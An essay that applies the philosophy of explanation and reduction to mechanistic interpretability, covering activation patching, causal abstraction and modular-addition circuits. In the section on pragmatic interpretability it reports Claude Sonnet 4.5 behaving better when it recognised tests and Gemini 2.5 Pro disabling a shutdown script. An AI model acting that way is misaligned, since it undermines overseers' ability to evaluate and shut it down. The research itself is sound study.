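In *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975), Putnam made a separate argument about which explanations are good ones. A board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the peg and board are rigid and the diagonal of the peg's face, about 1.33 inches, is longer than the round hole's diameter. One could in principle deduce the same result from the positions and forces of all the particles in the peg and board. Putnam thought this deduction would be either no explanation or a terrible one, because it buries the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. The geometrical explanation is also more general, since it applies to a peg of any rigid material.

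In "Mental Causation" (1992), Stephen Yablo proposed a condition on causes that fits this case. His example is a pigeon called Sophie who has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for her to peck, but she would also have pecked at a crimson one, so its being red is a better candidate for the cause. Yablo's condition, which he calls *proportionality*, is that a cause should include everything the effect depended on and nothing more. If Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet, citing the triangle's redness would leave out something the effect depended on.

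Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit have a different account, which they call *program explanation*. When water boils in a closed flask and the glass cracks, a particular molecule strikes the decisive blow, but if it had missed, another would very probably have done the same. According to Jackson and Pettit, the water's temperature explains the crack because it ensures that some molecule will break the glass, much as a computer program ensures a result that the electronics produce. The temperature is not, in their view, a further cause acting on the glass alongside the molecules. They think a higher-level property can explain an effect without producing it, whereas Yablo counts that property as the cause.

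Both accounts apply to the model that admits its mistake. If the reply would have been the same for any strong activation of the internal state, "the state was on" explains the reply better than the exact values do. The exact values would help explain why the admission had a probability of 0.93 rather than 0.90.

Putnam appeals to generality, but Haug argues in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* that a higher-level explanation can be better even if the property has only one realisation. This matters to a researcher who studies only one network. Suppose a ball moves in a straight line without spinning. One description gives an equation for its position, and another adds an equation that sets its rotation to zero. Both apply to the same balls, so neither is more general, but the first explains the ball's position better because the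 rotation doesn't affect the position. By the same reasoning, an explanation of a model's reply improves when it leaves out activations that had no effect on the reply, whether or not any other model works differently.

### Replies on behalf of reduction

Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, replied that Putnam's peg example does not count against reduction if reduction requires only that one can derive the higher-level facts, however tediously. Putnam had also argued that the laws of economics depend on conditions that are accidental from the point of view of physics. Lugg pointed out that this is true within physics as well, since the pressure of a gas depends on its container as well as its molecules. So the weights need not imply facts about honest behaviour by themselves, because the derivation can use facts about the conversation as auxiliary assumptions.

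Ernest Nagel's model also has a problem with derivability, which Kenneth Schaffner addressed in 1967. Galileo's law says that a falling body accelerates at a constant rate, but on Newton's theory the acceleration grows as the body approaches the centre of the Earth. At a height of ten kilometres it is about 0.3 per cent less than at sea level. Since the two theories conflict, one cannot strictly derive Galileo's law from Newton's. Schaffner proposed deriving a corrected version of the old theory instead. The corrected version must closely resemble the original, make more accurate predictions in almost all cases, and show why the original was wrong and why it still worked so well. *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) defends a model along these lines.

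Schaffner's revision could help with the concept of honesty. The everyday concept assumes a speaker with settled beliefs, and a language model may not have states that quite fit that description. Researchers might define a corrected concept that refers only to the states controlling what the model asserts. But they might keep correcting it until it fits whatever they can measure. Schaffner's requirement that the corrected concept closely resemble the original guards against this, at least if the new one still separates an honest mistake from a lie.

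Another reply is that reduction can be local. Pain in general may have no single physical counterpart, but human pain might. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, attributes this point to Thomas Nagel (1965). The standard example of reduction seems to be local too. Mean kinetic energy is the counterpart of temperature in an ideal gas, but radiation in a space without molecules also has a temperature. Sober accepts local reductions but thinks they leave open whether a general psychology can be reduced, since a theory of human pain does not reduce a psychology that makes claims about pain in general.

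Sober's own objection is that Putnam and Fodor undervalue detail. The peg's green colour does not explain why it goes through the square hole, because colour makes no difference. The particles are relevant, because they make the peg square and rigid. He compares them to the ingredients of cigarette smoke. Suppose half of all cigarettes contain an ingredient that gives smokers a 10 per cent chance of lung cancer, and the other half contain one that gives them a 20 per cent chance. If we know only that someone smoked, we put his chance at 15 per cent. Knowing which ingredient he inhaled gives a more accurate figure and might also affect the treatment. Sober concludes that general and detailed explanations have different virtues and that choosing between them is a matter of taste.

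Sober also doubts that a list of realisations joined by "or" spoils an explanation. If every realisation of one property leads to some realisation of another, we can derive the higher-level law from the list, and he thinks this makes the law much less mysterious.

Lauren Ross answers that Sober's argument works for single events, but that multiple realisation matters most when we want to explain a type of event. She argues that lower-level detail can then be objectively less explanatory. Her distinction seems right for language models. An engineer needs the details of a particular model to explain why it failed to report one mistake, but needs to know what models of many designs have in common to explain why they report their mistakes.

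### One set of weights and models in general

Much of the objection from multiple realisation does not apply to one fixed set of weights. A researcher needs a bridge principle only for this model, as a physicist might need one only for gases, so it does not matter that other networks do the same sum by different means. But a single model can also realise one property in several ways. It might register a mistake in arithmetic in one set of activations and a mistake about history in another. The principle would then contain an "or", and the researcher would have to explain why both states count as registering a mistake.

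In theory, someone could get a true but useless principle linking a fixed model's activations to honesty by going through every possible input, recording the activations each time, and listing every case in which the model was honest. The number of possible inputs is finite because the model accepts them only up to a certain length, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are already 10^50 inputs of just ten tokens. The list also could not explain what makes outputs honest, because someone would have to decide which ones were honest before drawing it up.

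Further training changes a model's weights and therefore the effects of a given pattern of activations. Researchers would have to check again whether the principle linking that pattern to a behavioural term holds for the new model, even if the model keeps the same name.

A principle for models in general has to describe an organisation that different networks could share, without mentioning particular activations. For example, it could describe a state that depends on whether the answer was wrong and a report that depends on that state. The next section discusses *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), which offers a precise way to say when a network has such an organisation. Researchers would still have to find the relevant states separately in each model.

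They would also need evidence that the models share the organisation before applying findings about one model to another. Jaegwon Kim makes the general point with jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade examined so far were green, but all were jadeite, this would be no reason to expect nephrite to be green.

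## What a causal account of a network's internals establishes

The evidence for a causal account of a network comes from interventions on its activations. What each intervention establishes depends on what the researcher changed and what they compared the result with.

### Ablation, patching and circuits

The simplest intervention is ablation. A researcher picks a component, such as a neuron or an attention head, which moves information between tokens. They run the model on a prompt with the component's activations set to zero and measure how far the right token's score falls relative to a wrong token's. If the model no longer completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the component mattered to that answer in some way.

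The unit could have mattered in many ways. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations on this prompt also represent that the sentence is in English and states a fact about a place. Ablation might break the answer by disturbing any of this information. Zero is also an arbitrary value for a unit whose activation is normally 2.5, so some researchers set the unit to its average over many prompts instead.

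Activation patching is more selective:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
3. See how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift towards "Paris" means that the component carries information that depends on the landmark. If the saved activations came from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same steps would identify components whose activations depend on the language.

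Zeroing neurons can lead to a different conclusion from replacing their activations with those from another input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected twelve neurons in a small language model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons hardly changed it. The effect also carried over to rephrased questions and to new ones. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The neurons take nearly the same values whatever the question, so the answer depends on a roughly constant signal. There is no evidence that this signal has anything to do with knowledge of capitals, though the zeroing results alone might have suggested that the neurons store it.

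The direction of patching matters too. Call a prompt on which the model shows the behaviour clean, and an altered one on which it does not corrupted. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (*denoising*) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run (*noising*) tests whether the behaviour needs them. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C:

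- If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour.
- If C needs only one of them, corrupting A alone achieves nothing, because B still does the job. Restoring A alone brings the behaviour back.

A researcher who only corrupts components could test an important one and conclude that it does nothing. Some models, for example, have backup heads that take over a task only when the usual heads fail. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the original component still looked relevant, but much less so than it was.

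To find a circuit, researchers usually begin by patching components one at a time and keeping those with large effects. They can then let a patch reach only one later component at a time, which reveals whether one component affects the output directly or through another. Finally, they corrupt everything outside the proposed circuit and check that the behaviour persists. If it does, they may conclude that these components are enough to produce the behaviour on prompts like the ones they used, but not that the circuit is the smallest one that would do so or that it operates on other kinds of prompt.

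### Correlation, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: whether A is associated with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different. Evidence for a claim on one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, applies the ladder to refusal, a model's declining to do what a user asks.

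Correlation is the weakest kind of evidence. Researchers collect prompts, note whether the model refused each one, and test whether the activations h at some layer predict the outcome y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). A layer can predict refusals without playing any part in producing them. For example, an earlier layer might register that the prompt mentions weapons, and this might affect both h and the refusal by separate routes.

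Next, the researchers intervene by setting the activations to a chosen value h̃. They compare the refusal rate under this intervention, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the ordinary rate, where "do" means that they imposed the value rather than observed it. If the rates differ, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. This does not show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it would normally refuse.

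The top rung, counterfactuals, concerns a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt that succeeded. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without further assumptions or controlled data. For a network, this seems too strict, at least for the narrowest claims. A researcher can run the same weights on the same prompt again with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't go back and see how a treated patient would have fared without the drug. Claims that interpret the change are harder to support. To show that "the model complied because it did not recognise the request as harmful", a researcher has to know what the activation represents and what else should stay fixed when it changes.

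Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports, often because of words like "encodes" or "the circuit". They blame unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings, but the gap still matters for research on honesty. If adding a certain pattern to a model's activations makes its reports more honest, researchers have a way to control the reports, but the model may not use that pattern when nobody adds it.

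*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that a patch can even succeed by a route that the model never normally uses. In a made-up example with two units, the first is 1 when the prompt mentions the Louvre and −1 when it mentions the Colosseum, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, though a positive value would make the model more likely to write "Paris". The activations are therefore (1, 0) for the Louvre and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum.

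Researchers often patch a direction that runs across several units. Suppose they choose the direction along which both of these units rise together. Giving the Colosseum run the Louvre's value in this direction adds 1 to each unit, which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second unit is now active, and the model writes "Paris". The patch changes the answer as intended, even though neither unit normally passes information about the landmark to later layers.

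### Matching a network to an algorithm

To test a claim about what a component computes, researchers need to compare the network with an explicit algorithm. Causal abstraction is the standard way to make this comparison.

Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. Both a network and a simple algorithm are causal models in this sense. Run(M) is the full list of values that the variables of a model M take when computed in order. The basic intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. In an *interchange intervention*, the constant is the value the variable would have had on a different input, so patching in activations from another prompt is an interchange intervention on a network.

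Let L be the network and H the algorithm. The comparison needs two translations: τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Between them they must cover every state of the algorithm and every intervention on it that is under study. The match is exact if, for every network intervention i that ω translates,

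τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where the subscript marks the model after the intervention. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place.

In the simplest case, called *constructive abstraction*, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of units, and no unit belongs to two groups. Trained networks rarely have this structure. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where two matching pairs or two mismatched pairs count as "same". The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of units until they rotated the coordinates in which they described a layer's activations. Geiger and colleagues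 therefore allow a change of coordinates before the grouping, and say that a network *implements* an algorithm if the two then match. The main difficulty is deciding how drastic a change to allow.

### A network that adds three numbers

The Stanford AI Lab explained the test on its blog with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z, and that a certain group of units holds S.

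The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and gets 6. On a source input, (4, 5, 9), the network gives 18. If the hypothesis is right, the units hold 4 + 5 = 9 during the source run. The researcher then runs the base input again but overwrites those units with their activations from the source run. The hypothesis predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12.

A rival hypothesis is that the network first computes y + z and then adds x. If the units hold y + z, the transplant brings in 5 + 9 = 14, and the output should be 1 + 14 = 15. An output of 12 would count against this hypothesis, even though both algorithms give the same answer to every sum when nothing is transplanted.

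But one transplant is not enough. The output would also be 12 if the units held only z, since 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. A different source, (4, 5, 7), separates these two possibilities:

| What the units hold | Output with source (4, 5, 9) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 15 | 13 |
| z alone | 12 | 10 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| the whole sum | 18 | 16 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

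Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of transplants after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. A network can get every ordinary sum right and still score badly, in which case it probably adds in some other way. With transplants, researchers can answer Woodward's question of what would have happened if things had been different, for states inside the network as well as for its inputs.

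An algorithm can get a perfect score even if the network never computes the algorithm's intermediate values. For example, a network could copy x, y and z into three separate units and then add all three in a single step. If the units for x and y are treated as one group representing x + y, transplanting both from the source gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as predicted, and the prediction also holds for every other pair of inputs. The units for y and z, taken as a group, pass the same test for y + z. Both algorithms are therefore constructive abstractions of this network, although it computes neither intermediate sum. A finer intervention would reveal this. Transplanting only the unit for x gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, so part of the group has its own effect, and neither algorithm gives any reason to expect separate units for x and y that both feed the final step.

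### Many explanations of the same network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) set out to count how many explanations a network can have. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret the units in each of these circuits as logic gates whose values fit the activations. They found 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

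They also tried the reverse procedure, starting from an algorithm and looking for where the network might implement it. They tested only two algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both", and requires both to be true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and requires at least one of them to be true. Both algorithms matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network across the two.

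This kind of result is easy to get with XOR because, apart from a little random noise, the network sees only four inputs, and many arrangements of gates agree on four cases. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had only one.

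Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but both explanations could be correct, since a network might do the same calculation twice, as backup heads suggest. Explanations that propose different algorithms are a bigger problem. Each implies that the network gets XOR right, so the network's success cannot help anyone choose between them. They may, however, imply different results if somebody altered the network or gave it unfamiliar inputs.

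Yavuz found a related problem in ordinary language models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had published an example in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three small models. For each, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In the *Lion King* case, the answer to that question was "Simba". This patching made the models prefer the first-step answer on 28 of 32 questions.

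Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In one model, four neurons were enough to produce "Simba". On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer on its own. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz treats that pattern as exploratory. Anyone who says that a model answered as it did because of "these twelve neurons" therefore often names more neurons than the change required and overlooks that different neurons could have caused it.

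### Any algorithm, given a flexible enough mapping

A more general result comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that if researchers may use any reversible change of coordinates, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The theorem counts only interchange interventions and makes five assumptions:

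- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the steps of the algorithm to fit into it in the right order.
- The network gets the task right.

Roughly, if a layer's activations identify the input exactly, a complicated enough mapping can compute from them the value of any variable in any algorithm, then relabel the activations to match. After a transplant, the mapping only has to produce some activation pattern that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. In the adding network, a single layer could be found to hold x + y, y + z, or anything else that can be calculated from the three numbers, because the mapping does almost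 all the computation.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings on real models. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. With flexible enough mappings, the match was perfect even for untrained language models with random weights. The theorem does not cover this result, since an untrained model cannot do the task. A researcher who relied on the accuracy score alone would have wrongly concluded that these models were following the algorithm.

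When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy collapsed. Mappings limited to linear functions, such as rotations, gave more sensible results, because their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance did during training. Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes it tempting to trust linear mappings, but they cannot formally justify doing so.

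### Implementation is not yet explanation

Geiger and colleagues largely accept the theorem. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some mapping, even a contrived one, makes the two match, because the mapping lets us control the network and answer what-if questions about it, as a causal account is supposed to. In their view, the feeling that a network does not *really* follow an algorithm is about whether the algorithm gives a good explanation.

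They argue that a good explanation has to generalise. People see only a small sample of what a model does and want to know what it will do elsewhere, including after more training, and tasks seldom have sharp boundaries. A child might be able to say whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If we explain this by saying that she compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect her to succeed with up and down arrows too, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, we were wrong about what she had learned. The mapping that didn't hold for new names fails as an explanation in the same way.

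This reply seems right, and there is a further reason to restrict the mapping when we want to explain why a network gets a task right. The theorem assumes that the network does get it right. If any mapping is allowed, the claim that a network computes x + y and then adds z therefore follows from the fact that it adds correctly, together with some general facts about its size and the information it keeps. A claim that follows in this way can hardly explain why the network adds correctly. Limiting the mappings in advance, for example to rotations, avoids this circularity, because a network that adds correctly might then fail the test.

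Generalisation can eliminate contrived mappings, but several reasonable ones may survive. It also comes in degrees, whereas causal abstraction is defined so that two models either match or do not. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but objects to this binary definition because explanations can be partly right.

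Geiger and colleagues point to approximate versions of the definition and discuss a network that compares shapes correctly except for one mismatched pair, which it treats as the same. Strictly, the network implements an algorithm with that exception built in. They suggest that the simpler algorithm without the exception may still explain more, because it lets us attribute the wrong answer to the network's misrepresentation of the pair. If we use the algorithm with the exception, there is no mistake to explain. So the algorithm that best fits a network's behaviour can differ from the one that best explains its successes and failures.

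### Is a useful intervention enough?

In late 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that a Google DeepMind team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks, after what the team considered disappointing progress by itself and others. The team now judges its work by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a goal too distant to test directly. Neel Nanda, Heimersheim's co-author on the guide to patching, presented the change in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

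The team's main example is work by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, but only because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to derive a pattern of activations for this recognition, then subtracted the pattern while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers could do this with only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

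Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Google DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

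Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative about other situations only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. This brings back the question the pragmatic approach was supposed to avoid. Both sides cite the poor record of classifiers built from sparse autoencoders, which redescribe activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Google DeepMind had expected these classifiers to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary ones, but they mostly did not. The team concluded that it should have tried them on practical tasks sooner. Joshi and colleagues argue that the training data was not varied enough to determine which features would carry over to unfamiliar data, and that a theory of what the data can determine would have made the failure predictable.

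The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Google DeepMind also warns against relying too heavily on a proxy, citing a lie detector that does well on a benchmark but misses real deception because it catches only explicit admissions. It accepts that a proxy task can simply be a prediction that would be false if the researchers had misunderstood the model.

The pragmatic argument is persuasive for choosing what to work on, but a useful intervention may answer a different question from the one asked. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is good evidence that recognising a test had been suppressing some bad behaviour. It does not explain why the model still behaved well in the other 92 per cent or so of cases.

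### Which question the account answers

A successful causal account answers the token question, one of the three questions about 36 + 59. It identifies the activations that led the model to write "95" and what the model would have written if those activations had been different.

To answer the correctness question, the account has to include an abstraction whose variables stand for numbers, and it has to find that abstraction with a mapping that could have failed. The rest of the answer is mathematical. If the adding network computes x + y and then adds z, its output is right because (x + y) + z is the sum of the three numbers. No intervention on the network could establish or change that fact.

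The reliability question can be answered only for the range of inputs over which the abstraction holds. If all the transplants used single digits, the account covers only single-digit sums.

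## Correct answers: what reverse-engineered arithmetic explains

Researchers have come closest to explaining why a network's answers are right for modular addition, the kind people do on clocks. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because clocks add modulo 12, which means the count starts over after 12. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. It had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions. The network soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, it also answered nearly all the others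 correctly. The researchers then used its weights and activations to work out how it added.

### Turning numbers into angles

Imagine a dial with a pointer. To represent a number a, turn the pointer by a/p of a full circle, where p is the modulus. The network stores the pointer's horizontal and vertical position, which are the cosine and sine of the angle 2πa/p. Turning the pointer further by b brings it to the position for a + b. A full circle makes no difference to where the pointer ends up, so the network needs no separate step to subtract p. It can get the new position from the old ones by multiplying and adding:

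cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Next, the network scores every candidate answer c. In effect, it turns the pointer back by c and checks how close this brings it to the starting point. The cosine of the remaining angle is 1 if the pointer is exactly back at the start, and lower otherwise. The network does this on several dials at once. On dial k, each number turns the pointer k times as far as on the basic dial. The total score is

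score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the sum runs over a few values of k, known as frequencies.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. Since 3 + 5 = 8, the right answer is 1.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer has the highest score, but its neighbours 0 and 2 are not far behind. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores −0.5, because one that scores high at one frequency scores low at the others.

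Every wrong candidate gets the same total. Seven points spaced evenly around a circle balance, so their horizontal positions add up to zero. For any wrong candidate, the pointer lands on each of these points once as k runs from 0 to 6, so the seven terms add up to zero. The term for k = 0 is 1, and the terms for 4, 5 and 6 equal those for 3, 2 and 1. So 1 plus twice the total is zero, and the total is −0.5.

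### Why the right answer wins

The cosine of an angle is 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, so a candidate c scores 1 on dial k only if k(a + b − c) is a multiple of p. If p is prime and k is smaller than p, this happens only when a + b − c is itself a multiple of p, that is, when c is the right answer. The right answer therefore gets the highest possible score on every dial, and no other candidate gets that score on any dial.

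That argument, together with the finding that this network ranks its candidates by the formula, explains why the network's answers are correct. This explanation meets Thomas Nagel's requirement because it would be false of a network that added wrongly. It also covers all 12,769 questions, so it answers the reliability question equally well.

One frequency would be enough if the network calculated exactly, but it calculates only approximately. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.9985, so a tiny error could reverse their order. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6. The extra frequencies widen the gap, which explains why the right answer still scores highest when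 the calculation is slightly off.

### Evidence that the network works this way

The network's weights and activations have the regular structure that the method requires. Nanda and colleagues found that its representations of the numbers consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and that later parts of the network make significant use of only five. The weights from the neurons to the output pick out ten patterns of activation, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies. The activations measured along these patterns matched the cosines and sines of the summed angles that the formulas predict, with a fit of 93 to 98 per cent.

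The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss, a measure of error that falls as the right answers get more probability, dropped to about a fifth of its previous value. So the 5 per cent that the formula leaves out was making the answers slightly worse. When they instead removed the ten patterns from the activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (about 4.73).

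The mathematical argument applies to the formula, which the network only approximates. Proving that the network itself gets a given share of questions right requires bounding the effect of the remainder, which the next section discusses.

### The same sums by another method

Networks also learn methods other than this one, which is now usually called the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and it used the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention heads so that the heads could not vary how much they took from each number. That network also placed the numbers on circles, but then used them differently, in a method the researchers called the Pizza.

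The Pizza method averages the positions of the two numbers on a circle. On a clock face, the points halfway between 1 and 3, between 12 and 4, and between 6 and 10 all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each of these pairs adds up to 4 modulo 12. Every possible sum has its own line through the centre, like the cuts that divide a pizza into slices, and the network determines which line the halfway point is on.

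The weakness of this method is pairs that lie opposite each other. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the one between 2 and 8. These pairs have different sums, but the centre lies on every line, so the method cannot tell them apart. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and these pairs get weak scores. In the formula, each frequency's term has an extra factor:

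|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It does not depend on the candidate answer c, so it shrinks every candidate's term by the same proportion, and the right answer still scores highest. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer now scores 1.75 and the next-best candidate 0.22, a gap of about 1.5 instead of 3.5.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the second network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. With one circle, the network got 32.8 per cent of its sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs a certain distance apart. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on the others, while the Clock network got every sum right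 with three.

The explanation of why the two networks are right is largely the same, because both rank candidates by a cosine that peaks at the correct sum. They differ in which answers are fragile. Zhong and colleagues found other networks that used neither method, or several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm that covers the different circuits. If that proposal holds up, the shared algorithm better explains why such networks add correctly, just as the triangle's being red, rather than its exact shade, explains why Yablo's pigeon pecked. A researcher would still need the details of a particular network to explain its mistakes. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) continues this work with two-layer networks and also examines how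 such features arise in training.

### Partial rules in language models

Language models have a harder task, because they add ordinary numbers of any size and learn to do it from text that is mostly about other things. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The prompts covered all four basic operations, with numbers small enough for each to be a single token. To find the components that matter, the researchers patched in activations from unrelated arithmetic problems. In Llama3-8B, their main example, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance when they replaced all activations outside the resulting circuit with averages.

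Inside the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one activates strongly when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to rules of this general kind, and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

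Several such rules can together determine an answer. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results from 140 to 165, and a third boosts results ending in 8. Only 158 fits all three, so it gets the most support. Since each rule is true of 226 − 68, this explains why the model's answer was correct as well as why it appeared. But the argument applies only to sums that activate these rules, and other sums need other arguments, whereas one identity covered every sum in the small network.

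Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. When several rules applied to the same prompt, switching off neurons belonging to those rules reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. These experiments are good evidence that the neurons help produce right answers in roughly the way their labels describe.

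The rules explain the model's errors less well. The researchers compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, expecting to find that too few rules applied to the wrong ones. Slightly more did, or at least more neurons were associated with those prompts on average. But the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was a little weaker on them. Since a weak push towards the right answer is close to what getting a sum wrong means, this finding shows where the failure occurs more than why.

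### Dials in language models

Two of the same models look more orderly in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

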